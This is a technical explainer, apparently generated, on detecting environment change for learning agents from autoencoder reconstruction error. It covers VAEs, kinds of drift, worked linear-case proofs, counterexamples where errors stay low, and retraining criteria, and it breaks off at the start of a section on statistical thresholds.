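# Detecting Environment Change from Autoencoder Reconstruction Error

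## Autoencoders, reconstruction error and changing environments

An autoencoder is a model that compresses an input into a shorter code, then reconstructs an approximation of the input from that code. The reconstruction error is the distance between the input and the approximation. An autoencoder trained on one kind of input usually reconstructs that kind well and other kinds worse, so engineers use the error to detect faulty or unusual data. An agent, meaning a robot or program that acts on what it observes, can also use the error to detect changes in its environment. If its autoencoder was trained in one environment and the errors later rise and stay high, the environment may have changed. However, some environmental changes don't affect the errors, and a change in the agent's behaviour alone can affect them.

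### What an agent observes

At each step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts that policy by trial and error to collect more reward. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment by its states, its actions and some functions. The transition function gives the next state after an action, the reward function gives the reward, and the observation function turns the state into the agent's observation.

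An agent's observations rarely include everything that affects its task. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses LunarLander, a simulated landing game, to test detectors of unfamiliar conditions. At each step, the agent receives eight numbers that describe its position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. Engine strength is not included, so the agent can detect a weakened engine only from how these numbers change over time.

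An agent's observation distribution is how often it receives each possible observation. This depends on both the environment and the agent, since every action affects what the agent observes next. Mittag and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where the classifier doesn't influence which test images it receives. A lander that starts to tip over, for example, will soon receive tilt readings that were rare or absent in training.

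A policy can fail in a new environment for the same reason. Training corrects the policy only on the observations that came up in training, so its actions on other observations are extrapolations. The failure can be hard to notice, because unfamiliar inputs don't necessarily make the policy's actions hesitant. Many agents also rely on a learned representation, which can fail too. An encoder compresses the camera image into a code, and the policy acts on that code alone. If the encoder was trained in rooms where all the food was red, its code may not represent green food, and then no policy that relies on the code can find any. Either part can also fail on its own. For example, an encoder may represent a new building accurately while the policy keeps pushing doors that now open the other way.

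### How an autoencoder works

*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) traces autoencoders back to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. The encoder is a function *g* that takes an input **x** of *n* numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a code **h** = *g*(**x**) of *q* numbers. The decoder is a function *f* that turns the code back into *n* numbers, the reconstruction **x̃** = *f*(**h**). In practice both are usually neural networks. Training adjusts their weights to minimize the average difference between **x** and **x̃** over many inputs. The inputs need no labels, since each one is its own target.

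With an unlimited code, the network could copy any input, so its error would carry no information about whether the input was familiar. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a code much smaller than the input (*q* < *n*), which forces the network to keep what the training inputs have in common and drop the rest. Michelucci shows the effect on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. With eight code numbers, the network rebuilds a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3. Sixteen are enough to make nearly every rebuilt digit legible, and 64 do much better. A detector whose code is too small will therefore rebuild even familiar inputs badly. An expressive network may instead rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well, which Mittag and colleagues list as the autoencoder's main limitation.

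The commonest measure of the difference is the mean squared error. For one observation with *n* pixels it is

$$e(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\tilde{x}_j)^2 .$$

Some authors leave out the division by *n*, which changes only the scale. Averaging *e* over many observations gives the reconstruction error of a whole data set.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The input is (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) and the autoencoder returns (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2). The differences are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the mean squared error is 0.03/4 = 0.0075. If the first two pixels are swapped, the input becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2). The autoencoder was not trained on this pattern and returns a compromise, say (0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2). The squared differences are now 0.16, 0.25, 0.01 and 0, and the error is 0.105, fourteen times as large. Neither error means much alone, because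 its size depends on the brightness scale. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, both errors would be about 65,000 times as large, but the ratio between them would be the same.

### The variational autoencoder

Many of the agents in this literature use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder returns a probability distribution *q*(*z*|**x**) over codes in place of a single code. The model draws a code *z* from that distribution, and the decoder turns it into a distribution *p*(**x**|*z*) over possible inputs. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

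$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|\mathbf{x})}\big[\log p(\mathbf{x}|z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\mathbf{x})\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{regulariser}} .$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is small when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width, this term reduces to the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction, up to a scale and a constant (Asperti and Trentin, 2020, *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders*). The first term of a VAE is therefore closely related to the error of an ordinary autoencoder, and a detector built on "VAE reconstruction error" uses only this term.

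The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It keeps the codes close to a fixed prior *p*(*z*), normally a standard Gaussian, so that decoding a code drawn from the prior produces a new, plausible sample. Some agents use this to rehearse old environments without storing old images. For one code number with mean μ and variance σ², the term equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. An encoder that returned those values for every input would convey nothing about the input, so the two terms conflict. Designers balance them by weighting the second term, and a lower weight generally gives sharper reconstructions.

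Reconstruction error depends on the model as well as on the data. In Asperti and Trentin's runs on a standard set of small photographs, the mean squared error fell from 0.0089 after 50 passes through the data to 0.0041 after 700. If an agent keeps training its VAE while it monitors the error, the error will fall even if the environment has not changed. Comparisons over time are easiest to interpret when the model is not trained between measurements.

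### From single errors to a distribution

Reconstruction errors vary even in a constant environment because some scenes are harder to reconstruct than others. A cluttered shelf, for example, is harder than a bare wall. Over a few hundred observations, the errors form a distribution. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (2026) shows histograms of the errors for an intact and a damaged four-legged robot, and sets its alarm threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the errors on training data. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile and counts inputs with errors above it as novel.

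With a threshold of this kind, the agent classifies each observation separately. By construction, about one familiar input in a hundred lies above the 99th percentile, so an agent that receives ten observations a second would label one "novel" about every ten seconds, even with nothing new around it. To detect a change, the agent has to compare a window of recent errors with a reference window from an earlier period. *S-TRIGGER* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019), one of the first agent systems built on this signal, compares the means of the two windows with a statistical test.

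### Kinds of change

An environment change, as used here, is a lasting change in what the environment shows the agent, how it responds to actions, or what it rewards. When the lamp over the workbench burns out, the environment has changed, and every later frame is darker. A moth that crosses the lens produces one very large error, but the next frame is normal again, so the moth is only a rare observation from an unchanged environment. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, formalize a related distinction for data streams. Let 𝒟ₜ be the distribution that produces the data at time *t*. The stream has drift if two times picked at random have a positive probability of having different distributions. Even a very unusual sample is not drift if 𝒟ₜ stays the same.

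Changes also differ in speed. The lamp fails between one frame and the next, whereas a lens collects dust over months. Hinder and colleagues call a smooth shift "incremental" and keep "gradual" for a period in which old and new observations arrive mixed. Both count as gradual change here, but they affect the histogram differently. If one observation in ten in the four-pixel example comes from the new environment, the mean error is 0.9 × 0.0075 + 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 0.017. This is more than double the old value, although nine observations in ten look exactly as before. With dust on the lens, every error rises slightly and no single one stands out. Mittag and colleagues simulate similarly slow mechanical wear by raising a scale factor on the lander's movements over 200 steps, and the first of those steps are almost indistinguishable from healthy ones.

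The other distinction concerns which part of the environment has changed.

- **Appearance.** The observation function changes, for example through new wallpaper or a tinted lens. The same state now looks different.
- **Dynamics.** Actions lead to different states than before, as on ice or with a weak motor. Each single image may look perfectly ordinary.
- **Reward.** The same states and actions now earn a different score. The fruit that gave points yesterday costs points today.

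An autoencoder fed with single images receives neither actions nor rewards. A change in appearance alters its input directly, but a change in dynamics does so only if the agent sees different things, or the same things in different proportions. A change in reward alters the input only if the agent responds by behaving differently. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that changing observation functions remain under-explored in reinforcement learning research compared with changing dynamics and rewards.

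*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that a component can change without affecting the distribution of the agent's trajectories under its current policy. For example, a robot with a broken left-turn motor moves normally on a route with only right turns. No passive detector can find this fault, so the agent would have to try a left turn.

### How a detector can be wrong

A false alarm is a report of change when no change of the kind the detector is meant to detect has occurred. A missed change is one the detector does not report. Detection delay is the number of steps from a change to the alarm.

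Detection delay and false alarms trade off against one another. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with noisy numbers whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at step 500 while their standard deviation stays at 1. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the raw data, but a running total of the evidence hovers near zero before the change and climbs afterwards. With the alarm threshold at 2, the delay is 60 steps. A threshold of 1 would raise the alarm sooner after a change, but in this run it raises a false alarm at step 112, nearly 400 steps before the change. Whether 60 steps is quick depends on how often observations arrive. It is one second at 60 observations a second and two months at one a day.

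Published detection delays need careful interpretation because they depend on how each paper counts changes that the detector never caught. Mittag and colleagues treat a missed change as if the alarm had come at the last step. In a full episode of 500 steps with the change at step 166, a miss therefore counts as a delay of about 333 steps, so a high average delay can reflect late alarms, missed changes or both.

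Whether a detector has made a mistake also depends on its purpose. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues want an alarm only when the VAE needs new training. If someone adds another obstacle of a familiar type, the observation distribution shifts, but the VAE can already reconstruct the scene, so they consider it correct to raise no alarm. For a robot that now has to steer around the obstacle, the lack of an alarm might be a missed change.

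### What the agent needs to find out, and what it can do

An alarm alone is not enough to answer all five questions an agent faces in a changing world: whether something has changed, when it changed, what changed, whether the change matters for the task, and whether the agent has been in this environment before.

Reconstruction error most directly addresses whether the environment has changed. The moment of change is harder to determine, because an alarm always comes late, by an unknown delay, and gradual change may have no single moment to find. A single error value per image cannot identify what has changed, since it cannot distinguish a new wall colour from a dirty lens. The error of each pixel can at least show which part of the image is affected.

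Reconstruction error also does not show whether a change affects the task. New wallpaper can produce a large error even though the task is the same, and a reversed reward can ruin the agent's results without changing the images at all. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) addresses this by monitoring both reward and observations with a world model, a learned model that predicts both. It uses both because reward may arrive rarely or late, and observations alone do not show how a change affects performance.

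The last question arises because environments can return, as when a delivery robot goes back to the same warehouse. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, stress that old experience can mislead after a change and become useful again when the earlier conditions come back. A single autoencoder that has learned both environments rebuilds both well, so its low error shows that the current environment is familiar but not which one it is. An agent with one model per environment can check which model fits best. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) does this with models of dynamics. Its detector searches for the closest known physics without using the reward or the environment's name.

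The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2021) gives the example of a planetary rover that halts when something looks odd and waits for instructions from ground control. A milder response is to be more cautious. For example, a ground robot can avoid strange-looking terrain if a slightly longer path over familiar ground is available. This makes sense when a failure would be far worse than the detour. An agent may also hand control to a simpler and safer controller.

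Retraining is slower and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses its skill at earlier ones. It also requires choosing which data to use. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) refreshes the agent's store of past experience after a detected change, so that the agent stops learning from outdated examples. MBCD, an earlier method discussed in the same paper, switches to another model when it detects a change. Switching to a stored policy is fast if the right one is available, but it requires an answer to the fifth question as well as the first. A false alarm causes a short pause for an agent that stops, but gives an agent that switches the wrong policy in a familiar room.

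## Proofs and counterexamples: which changes alter the reconstruction error

Once training has stopped, an autoencoder's weights are fixed, so its reconstruction error *e*(**x**) depends only on the observation **x**, not on actions, rewards or earlier frames. A VAE samples its code randomly, but for a given observation the code has the same distribution in every environment, so the argument still holds.

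### Equal observations give equal errors

*A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) shows that the distribution of observations drifts exactly when an observation *X* and its arrival time *T* are statistically dependent, meaning that *T* carries some information about *X*. If *X* and *T* are independent, then the reconstruction error *e*(*X*) is also independent of *T*, because a function of *X* cannot contain information about *T* that *X* lacks. An environment change that leaves the distribution of observations unchanged therefore leaves the distribution of errors unchanged, so no test on the errors can detect it, however much data is collected.

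The argument also has a quantitative form. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let δ be this distance between a window of observations before the change and a window after it. For any test that uses only the errors in the window,

$$P(\text{alarm after the change}) - P(\text{alarm before the change}) \le \delta .$$

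If δ is zero, the test raises alarms after the change exactly as often as it raises false ones before it.

In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) proves that, for models that rank company shares, scores computed from the inputs alone cannot beat chance at detecting a new relation between inputs and outcomes if the joint distribution of the inputs is unchanged. Sanderink also tested this on photographs, using the AUC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random changed case above a random unchanged one (0.5 is chance). With scores pooled over 10,000 images, the AUC was 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only their labels changed. The remedy in finance is to monitor the outcomes as well. An agent's nearest equivalents of these outcomes are its rewards and the observations that follow its actions.

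The converse is false, because the observation distribution can change while the error distribution stays the same. The error reduces thousands of pixel values to one number, so many different images have the same error. If an autoencoder produces the same distribution of errors in bedrooms as in kitchens, an agent can't tell from that distribution that it has moved from one to the other. Prediction errors have the same weakness. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that the correct answers can change while a model's error rate stays constant, whether the loss is the number of mistakes or the squared error. For example, a model that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1 whether the true value is 1 or −1.

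Some changes also disappear when a test averages over a window. In an example from the 2019 paper by Hinder and colleagues, the mean of the data follows a sine wave, and each window covers a whole number of cycles. The data drift all the time, yet any two windows contain the same mixture. A robot that compared one full day with the next would likewise miss the daily cycle of light. Its designer probably wants that, but a test can miss cycles that matter in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows more generally that streams can be constructed whose drift commonly used detection schemes do not detect.

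### Dynamics, reward and the agent's own behaviour

A robot patrols a circular corridor at constant speed and takes one picture per step. Its motor then weakens, and its speed halves. The robot spends twice as long at every point of the corridor, so over whole laps it receives each view in the same proportion as before. The histogram of single-frame errors therefore stays the same even though the dynamics have changed.

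The order of the errors does change, because successive frames now resemble each other more. A test that treats each window as an unordered set misses the fault, but a test of the correlation between successive errors might find it. This is why Sanderink requires the joint distribution of all the inputs to be the same, not just the distribution of each one. If someone instead swaps the motor's wires and the robot circles the other way, the sequence of errors runs backwards, and even the correlation between successive errors stays the same. To find that fault, a detector also needs the robot's commands as input.

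A change in reward affects the reconstruction error only by changing the agent's behaviour, so the error changes late, if at all, and by an amount that depends on which states the new policy visits. If collecting fruit now reduces the score, the agent may avoid the orchard and spend its time on a bare path. Its mean error would then fall, even though its task has become harder.

This last case shows, more generally, that behaviour alone can change the error. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, trained an autoencoder on all ten classes of handwritten digits and compared the errors across classes. Images of the digit 1 had much lower errors than most others. An error of 0.06 would be high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8, although all four are equally familiar.

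For an agent, the classes might be rooms. If it spends a share *w*ₖ of its time in room *k*, where the mean error is μₖ, its overall mean error is

$$\bar e = \sum_k w_k\,\mu_k .$$

Suppose the mean reconstruction error is 0.02 in the corridor and 0.08 in the cluttered kitchen. An agent that spends 80% of its time in the corridor and the rest in the kitchen has a mean error of 0.032. If its policy changes and it divides its time equally, the mean rises to 0.05, even though the house is the same. Over a few hundred frames, most statistical tests would detect this change in the observation distribution, but it would be wrong to conclude that the environment had changed. A change in policy can also hide a change in the environment. If a new, unfamiliar object raises the errors in the kitchen just as the agent begins to avoid the kitchen, the two effects may cancel.

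To correct for uneven errors, Goodge and colleagues find a new observation's neighbours, the training observations with the closest codes, and subtract the median of their errors from the new error. An error of 0.1 then counts as high if the neighbours' median is 0.02 and as ordinary if it is 0.06. They designed the method to find single anomalies, not to monitor agents, but it should remove much of the behaviour effect because it compares kitchen frames with kitchen frames. It depends on the encoder placing a new observation among suitable neighbours. If the encoder places frames from a new building among the kitchen codes, the subtraction will remove part of the increase that the agent is looking for.

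### The linear case, worked out

For a linear autoencoder, an exact formula determines which changes alter the mean error. When trained to its optimum, the autoencoder keeps the few directions in which the training data vary most and discards the others, as principal component analysis does. Let *P* be the orthogonal projection onto the kept directions, with all observations measured relative to the training mean. The reconstruction of an observation **x** is *P***x**, and the residual is (*I* − *P*)**x**, where *I* is the identity matrix.

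Now let new data arrive with mean **m** (again relative to the training mean) and covariance matrix *S*. Write **x** = **m** + **u**, where **u** has mean zero. The squared error, here without the division by the number of pixels, is

$$\|(I-P)\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \|(I-P)\mathbf{m}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbf{m}^\top(I-P)\mathbf{u} + \|(I-P)\mathbf{u}\|^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero because **u** does. The average of the last term is the total variance of the new data in the discarded directions, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (*I* − *P*)*S*. Hence

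$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-P\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \|(I-P)\mathbf{m}\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big((I-P)S\big).$$

Both terms contain the factor (*I* − *P*), so the mean error responds to a shift or a change in spread only in the directions that the autoencoder discards. The data can move any distance in the kept directions without changing the mean error.

In this example, each observation is a pair of nearly equal numbers, so the data lie close to the diagonal. Their standard deviation is 2 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it. An autoencoder with a single code number keeps only the position along the diagonal, so its expected squared error on familiar data is the variance across the diagonal, 0.01.

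| Change in the data | Mean across the diagonal | Variance across the diagonal | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shift of 10 along the diagonal | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ten times the spread along the diagonal | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shift of 0.3 across the diagonal | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Less scatter across the diagonal | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Shift of 0.08 across it, with less scatter | 0.08 | 0.0036 | 0.01 |

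Shifting the data by 10, which is five standard deviations, leaves the error at 0.01. A shift of only 0.3 in the other direction raises the error tenfold. When the scatter shrinks, the error falls to a quarter of its old value, so a one-sided test, which raises an alarm only when errors increase, would miss this change however long it ran.

In the last row, the shift adds 0.08² = 0.0064 to the mean error and the smaller scatter contributes 0.0036, so the mean error stays at 0.01. Comparing mean errors therefore cannot detect this change. Comparing whole histograms could, because for Gaussian data the standard deviation of the errors falls from about 0.014 to 0.011. ABCD, a detector for data streams, assumes that every change moves the mean error. This assumption does not hold in general, though it may hold often enough to be useful.

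The formula also implies that varied training data reduce false alarms from ordinary variation but make the error less sensitive to larger changes of the same kind. This is because the autoencoder keeps the directions in which its training data varied most. If a robot collects its images at all hours, brightness is likely to be one of those directions, and a lamp that burns out will then barely change the error. The same failure would show up in the error at once if the robot had been trained only on images taken at noon.

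### Low error far from the training data

The example of a shift of 10 along the diagonal uses a linear autoencoder, but real autoencoders are not linear. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) examines how much of the result carries over to nonlinear autoencoders.

The first proof covers principal component analysis and follows work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988. Let the columns of *V* be the kept directions, so that an observation **a** (written as a row) has the reconstruction **a***VV*ᵀ. Any combination of the kept directions has the form **a** = **c***V*ᵀ. Its reconstruction is **c***V*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ, which equals **a** because *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix. The error is therefore zero for every **c**, however large. If a point starts on the outer edge of the projected training data and moves outwards within the kept directions, its distance to every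 training point grows without limit while its error stays at zero. The proof extends to linear autoencoders whose encoder and decoder multiply out to the same *VV*ᵀ, and to those with constant offsets, which only reproduce the subtraction of the mean.

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A network of these units is linear within any region where no unit switches on or off. Bouman and Heskes argue that few units switch beyond the edge of the training data, so the network can behave there like a linear autoencoder and reconstruct distant points well. They prove this only for a toy data set on a diagonal line. For less trivial data, they trained small networks on 100 points from one cluster, 200 points from two clusters, or 100 points along a noisy parabola, and mapped the error across the plane. With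 one cluster, a region well outside the data had a lower error than much of the region containing the data. In practice, this low-error region may not extend forever, because the encoder and decoder need not match exactly far from the data.

Sigmoid units flatten out for large positive and large negative inputs, which makes far-off points hard to reconstruct. With a single cluster, the sigmoid network behaved as a detector should. With two clusters, its error in a band between them was lower than on many ordinary training points. So smoother units reduce the failure outside the data but still fail in the gaps between clusters. For an agent, an observation in such a gap might combine features of two familiar rooms but belong to neither.

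In the image experiments, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with two code numbers on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They then decoded a grid of codes into artificial images, passed each image through the autoencoder and looked for low errors. One image, which resembled none of the three digits, had an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as large. With an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s, they found a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for the training images. Another region of low error contained slanted 1s, which are rare but legitimate, so there the autoencoder had generalised as a user would want.

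These images are counterexamples, and they are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. Bouman and Heskes searched for them among the decoder's own outputs, which an autoencoder is most likely to reconstruct well. An ordinary change of environment is not selected to produce such images. The failure was also inconsistent. How easy it was to find depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and in some runs the regions of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. They find this concerning because a detector may work well on everything its designers try and still fail on later inputs. I think the same concern applies to agents, where the detector's purpose is to catch later changes. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such images before relying on a detector, and they suggest a gradient-based search for codes with many numbers,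 where a grid is impractical.

A detector can monitor the code as well as the error. In the two-number example, the shift of 10 along the diagonal moves the code by five standard deviations, which even a crude test would detect. Several methods add a distance or a density in code space for this reason. Bouman and Heskes caution that this can also fail, because an encoder maps many different inputs to the same code, so the code of a strange image can lie among those of ordinary ones.

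### A learned range that is too wide or too narrow

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures in a common geometric framework and adds an opposite failure. An autoencoder's learned range is the set of all outputs it can produce. Familiar data often come in several groups, such as different digits or rooms, and the paper models each group locally as a flat subspace. The ideal range is exactly the union of these subspaces.

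Suppose each observation consists of three numbers, with one familiar group on the *x*-axis and another on the *y*-axis. The smallest flat subspace that contains both lines, called their join, is the horizontal plane. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both lines must also reproduce every sum of their points, and therefore the entire plane. The point (1, 1, 0) thus has zero error even though it belongs to neither group. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. If the autoencoder's range equals the join and all the anomalies lie in it, every error is zero and the AUC is 0.5. A nonlinear network can in principle learn to reproduce only the two lines, but ordinary training does not push it to do so, because the loss is computed only on familiar data and does not penalize the network for reproducing other points.

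The range can also be too narrow. With too small a code, an autoencoder may keep only what the groups share and lose what distinguishes them. The paper derives a condition for this in the linear case. Let there be *M* equally common groups, with variance σ_W² in each shared direction and σ_C² in each direction that belongs to one group only. Averaged over all the data, a group's own direction has a variance of just σ_C²/*M*, because the other groups do not vary in it. The autoencoder therefore keeps the shared directions first whenever

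$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}.$$

With ten rooms, an autoencoder can discard the details of a single room before the shared features, even if those details vary up to ten times as much. Familiar observations then have large errors, which cause false alarms in a detector with a fixed threshold. A detector that compares two windows tolerates a high baseline, but the baseline now differs more from room to room, so the errors depend more on where the agent spends its time.

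These results concern the distance from an observation to the nearest point in the learned range. A real autoencoder may not return that point, so its error can be larger than this distance and may still reveal some changes even when the range is too wide.

The paper proposes two remedies. In the first, called Dynamic Push and Pull, the training procedure disturbs a familiar observation **s** slightly to give **s̃**, which the network reconstructs as **ŝ**. With *d* for distance, the additional loss is

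$$d(\hat{\mathbf{s}},\mathbf{s}) + \max\{0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde{\mathbf{s}},\mathbf{s}) - d(\hat{\mathbf{s}},\tilde{\mathbf{s}})\}.$$

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean original, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed version by a margin that grows with the size of the disturbance. The other remedy, nested carving, freezes the trained autoencoder and trains a second one on its codes in the same way, to remove unfamiliar combinations that the first failed to remove.

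On the digits 4, 5 and 7, with the remaining digits as anomalies, the full method raised the AUC from 0.866 for a reproduction of Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder to 0.929. Part of this gain came from enlarging the code from two numbers to nine rather than from the new training. The larger code alone raised the AUC to 0.893, and adding only Push and Pull raised it by a further 0.004. Nested carving and a penalty that favours sparse codes accounted for most of the rest. The errors of individual digits fit the geometry fairly well. An 8 had a large error in the image and a small one in the code. A 1 had the reverse, as one would expect if it lay within the join of the familiar digits.

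Gains on other datasets varied. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average AUC was 0.717, against 0.696 for the best earlier method compared. On a set of heart records, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms, rose from 60.0% to 70.8%, with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points between runs. For these standard benchmarks, the version of each network to keep was chosen using a validation set that contained anomalies. An agent has no such set for a change that has not happened yet, so it might not get the full benefit.

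The largest gain came in a test that resembles a change in how a robot's environment looks. Yamaç and colleagues trained networks on sharp, clean images and tested whether reconstruction error could identify noise, blur, rain and underwater scenes. Averaged over 16 settings, the AUC was 0.504 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.941 for the full method. The disturbances used in training included blur and noise but not rain or underwater scenes, yet the method still reached 0.958 on rain and 0.985 on underwater scenes. The mathematical guarantee is narrower and covers only disturbances like those sampled in training.

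### Why simple images can have low errors

In the same experiment, a VAE trained on clean images reconstructed blurred images more accurately than clean ones. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 27.59 decibels on clean images and 37.01 on the most strongly blurred ones. Since 10 decibels more means a squared error one tenth as large, its squared error was almost nine times smaller on the blurred images. Over all the blur settings, its AUC was 0.133, so blurred images usually had lower error than clean ones and were ranked as more familiar.

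The linear formula helps explain this. An autoencoder with a limited code keeps broad patterns of light and dark, which account for much of the variation in images, and loses fine detail. Its error on a clean image consists largely of that lost detail. Blur lowers the error by removing the detail before the image reaches the encoder. Fog lowers it by reducing contrast. If fog halves every pixel's deviation from the average training image, the covariance *S* falls to a quarter of its original value, and the error falls by the same factor in the linear case. A robot that drives into fog, or up to a blank wall, may therefore record unusually low errors in a place it has never been.

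Not every autoencoder behaves like this. In the same test, the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction quality was 63.04 decibels on clean images and 62.72 on the most blurred ones. It reconstructed nearly everything almost perfectly, so its error contained little information about blur. With the full method, quality fell from 43.07 to 31.79 decibels under blur, so error rose with blur, as a detector needs. However, the full method's squared error on clean images was about a hundred times that of the ordinary autoencoder.

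Researchers had noticed the problem in VAEs well before this, and Bouman and Heskes review several of the explanations they proposed. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that VAEs completely failed to detect some unfamiliar data. Havtorn and colleagues suggested in 2021 that familiar and unfamiliar images share low-level features such as edges and textures, and Zhou proposed in 2022 that unfamiliar images produce weaker activations in the network. Others blamed an "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy any input. Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small enough code prevents such copying. The failures Bouman and Heskes found occurred with a code of just two numbers, so copying cannot be the whole explanation.

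A detector should also treat an unusual fall in the error as evidence of change. A two-sided test does this with little downside, but it cannot detect a change that leaves the errors the same, such as the shift along the diagonal.

### When a change in the error means that the model is out of date

An agent might use the error for the more modest purpose of deciding when its autoencoder needs retraining. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) studies when a change in a model's loss reliably indicates that need. Its framework explicitly includes models without labels, and for an ordinary autoencoder the loss is the mean reconstruction error.

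The optimal loss is the lowest loss that any model of a given type could reach on the current data. If a change leaves the optimal loss the same, the trained model's loss rises if and only if retraining would help. With enough data, the trained model starts close to the optimal loss. If its loss stays there after the change, no other model of the same type can do noticeably better. If its loss rises, a better model exists, and retraining will find one. This assumes a training method that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as the data grow, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

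If the optimal loss changes, the equivalence no longer holds, and the data along the diagonal give an example of each kind of mistake. Suppose a camera becomes noisier, raising the variance across the diagonal from 0.01 to 0.04. The error quadruples, but the diagonal is still the best direction to keep, and a retrained autoencoder would have the same error of 0.04. Retraining would therefore not help, although an engineer would still want to know about the noise. In the last row of the table, a shift of 0.08 and a smaller scatter cancel, so the old autoencoder's error stays at 0.01 and an alarm based on the mean error does not sound. A retrained autoencoder would subtract the new mean and reduce the error to 0.0036.

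Hinder and colleagues also prove two conditional results. If the optimal loss does not fall, a model that is no longer optimal will have a higher loss. If the optimal loss does not rise, a higher loss implies that the model is no longer optimal. An agent that moves to a visually simpler place may therefore miss changes, and one that moves to a more complex place may retrain unnecessarily. The paper's experiments with eight types of classifier on eleven data sets agree with the theory but include no autoencoders.

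The shift of 10 along the diagonal leaves the optimal loss at 0.01, and the old autoencoder is still optimal. The detector is therefore right not to signal a change if the only question is whether to retrain, as it is for Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, but wrong if the agent needs to know that its surroundings have changed.

For that second purpose, Hinder and colleagues set two requirements in their survey of drift detection. A detector should give the right answer with near certainty on any stream once it has enough data. It should also be "universally valid", meaning that with enough data its chance of an alarm on any stream with drift exceeds its chance of a false alarm on any stream without drift by at least a fixed margin. In the longer version of the survey, they conclude that detectors based on a model's loss, including the reconstruction error of autoencoders, meet neither requirement.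 The shift along the diagonal is a counterexample that shows why. The errors have exactly the same distribution before and after it, so a detector that receives only the errors must raise alarms at the same rate on a stream with this shift as on a stream without it.

The survey therefore calls such detectors unsuitable for general monitoring. That verdict assumes a detector must work on every conceivable stream, but a particular robot will meet only a few kinds of change. Experiments would have to show how many of these fall in directions that its autoencoder keeps. The survey's preferred alternatives work on the observations themselves. One of them trains a classifier to distinguish recent observations from older ones and reports drift if the classifier does better than chance. It would detect the shift of 10 along the diagonal almost immediately, because the old and new observations hardly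 overlap.

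## Statistical theory: deciding from the errors that a change has occurred

When an environment change alters the reconstruction errors, the agent still has to distinguish that effect from ordinary variation. A decision rule sets how large a difference must be before the agent raises an alarm.

Suppose a robot records ten frames a second and averages its errors over batches of 20 frames, producing a new average every two seconds. The errors are scaled so that these averages have a mean of 1 in the familiar environment. We assume that the averages follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.2 and, for now, that successive averages are independent.

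### A threshold at a percentile
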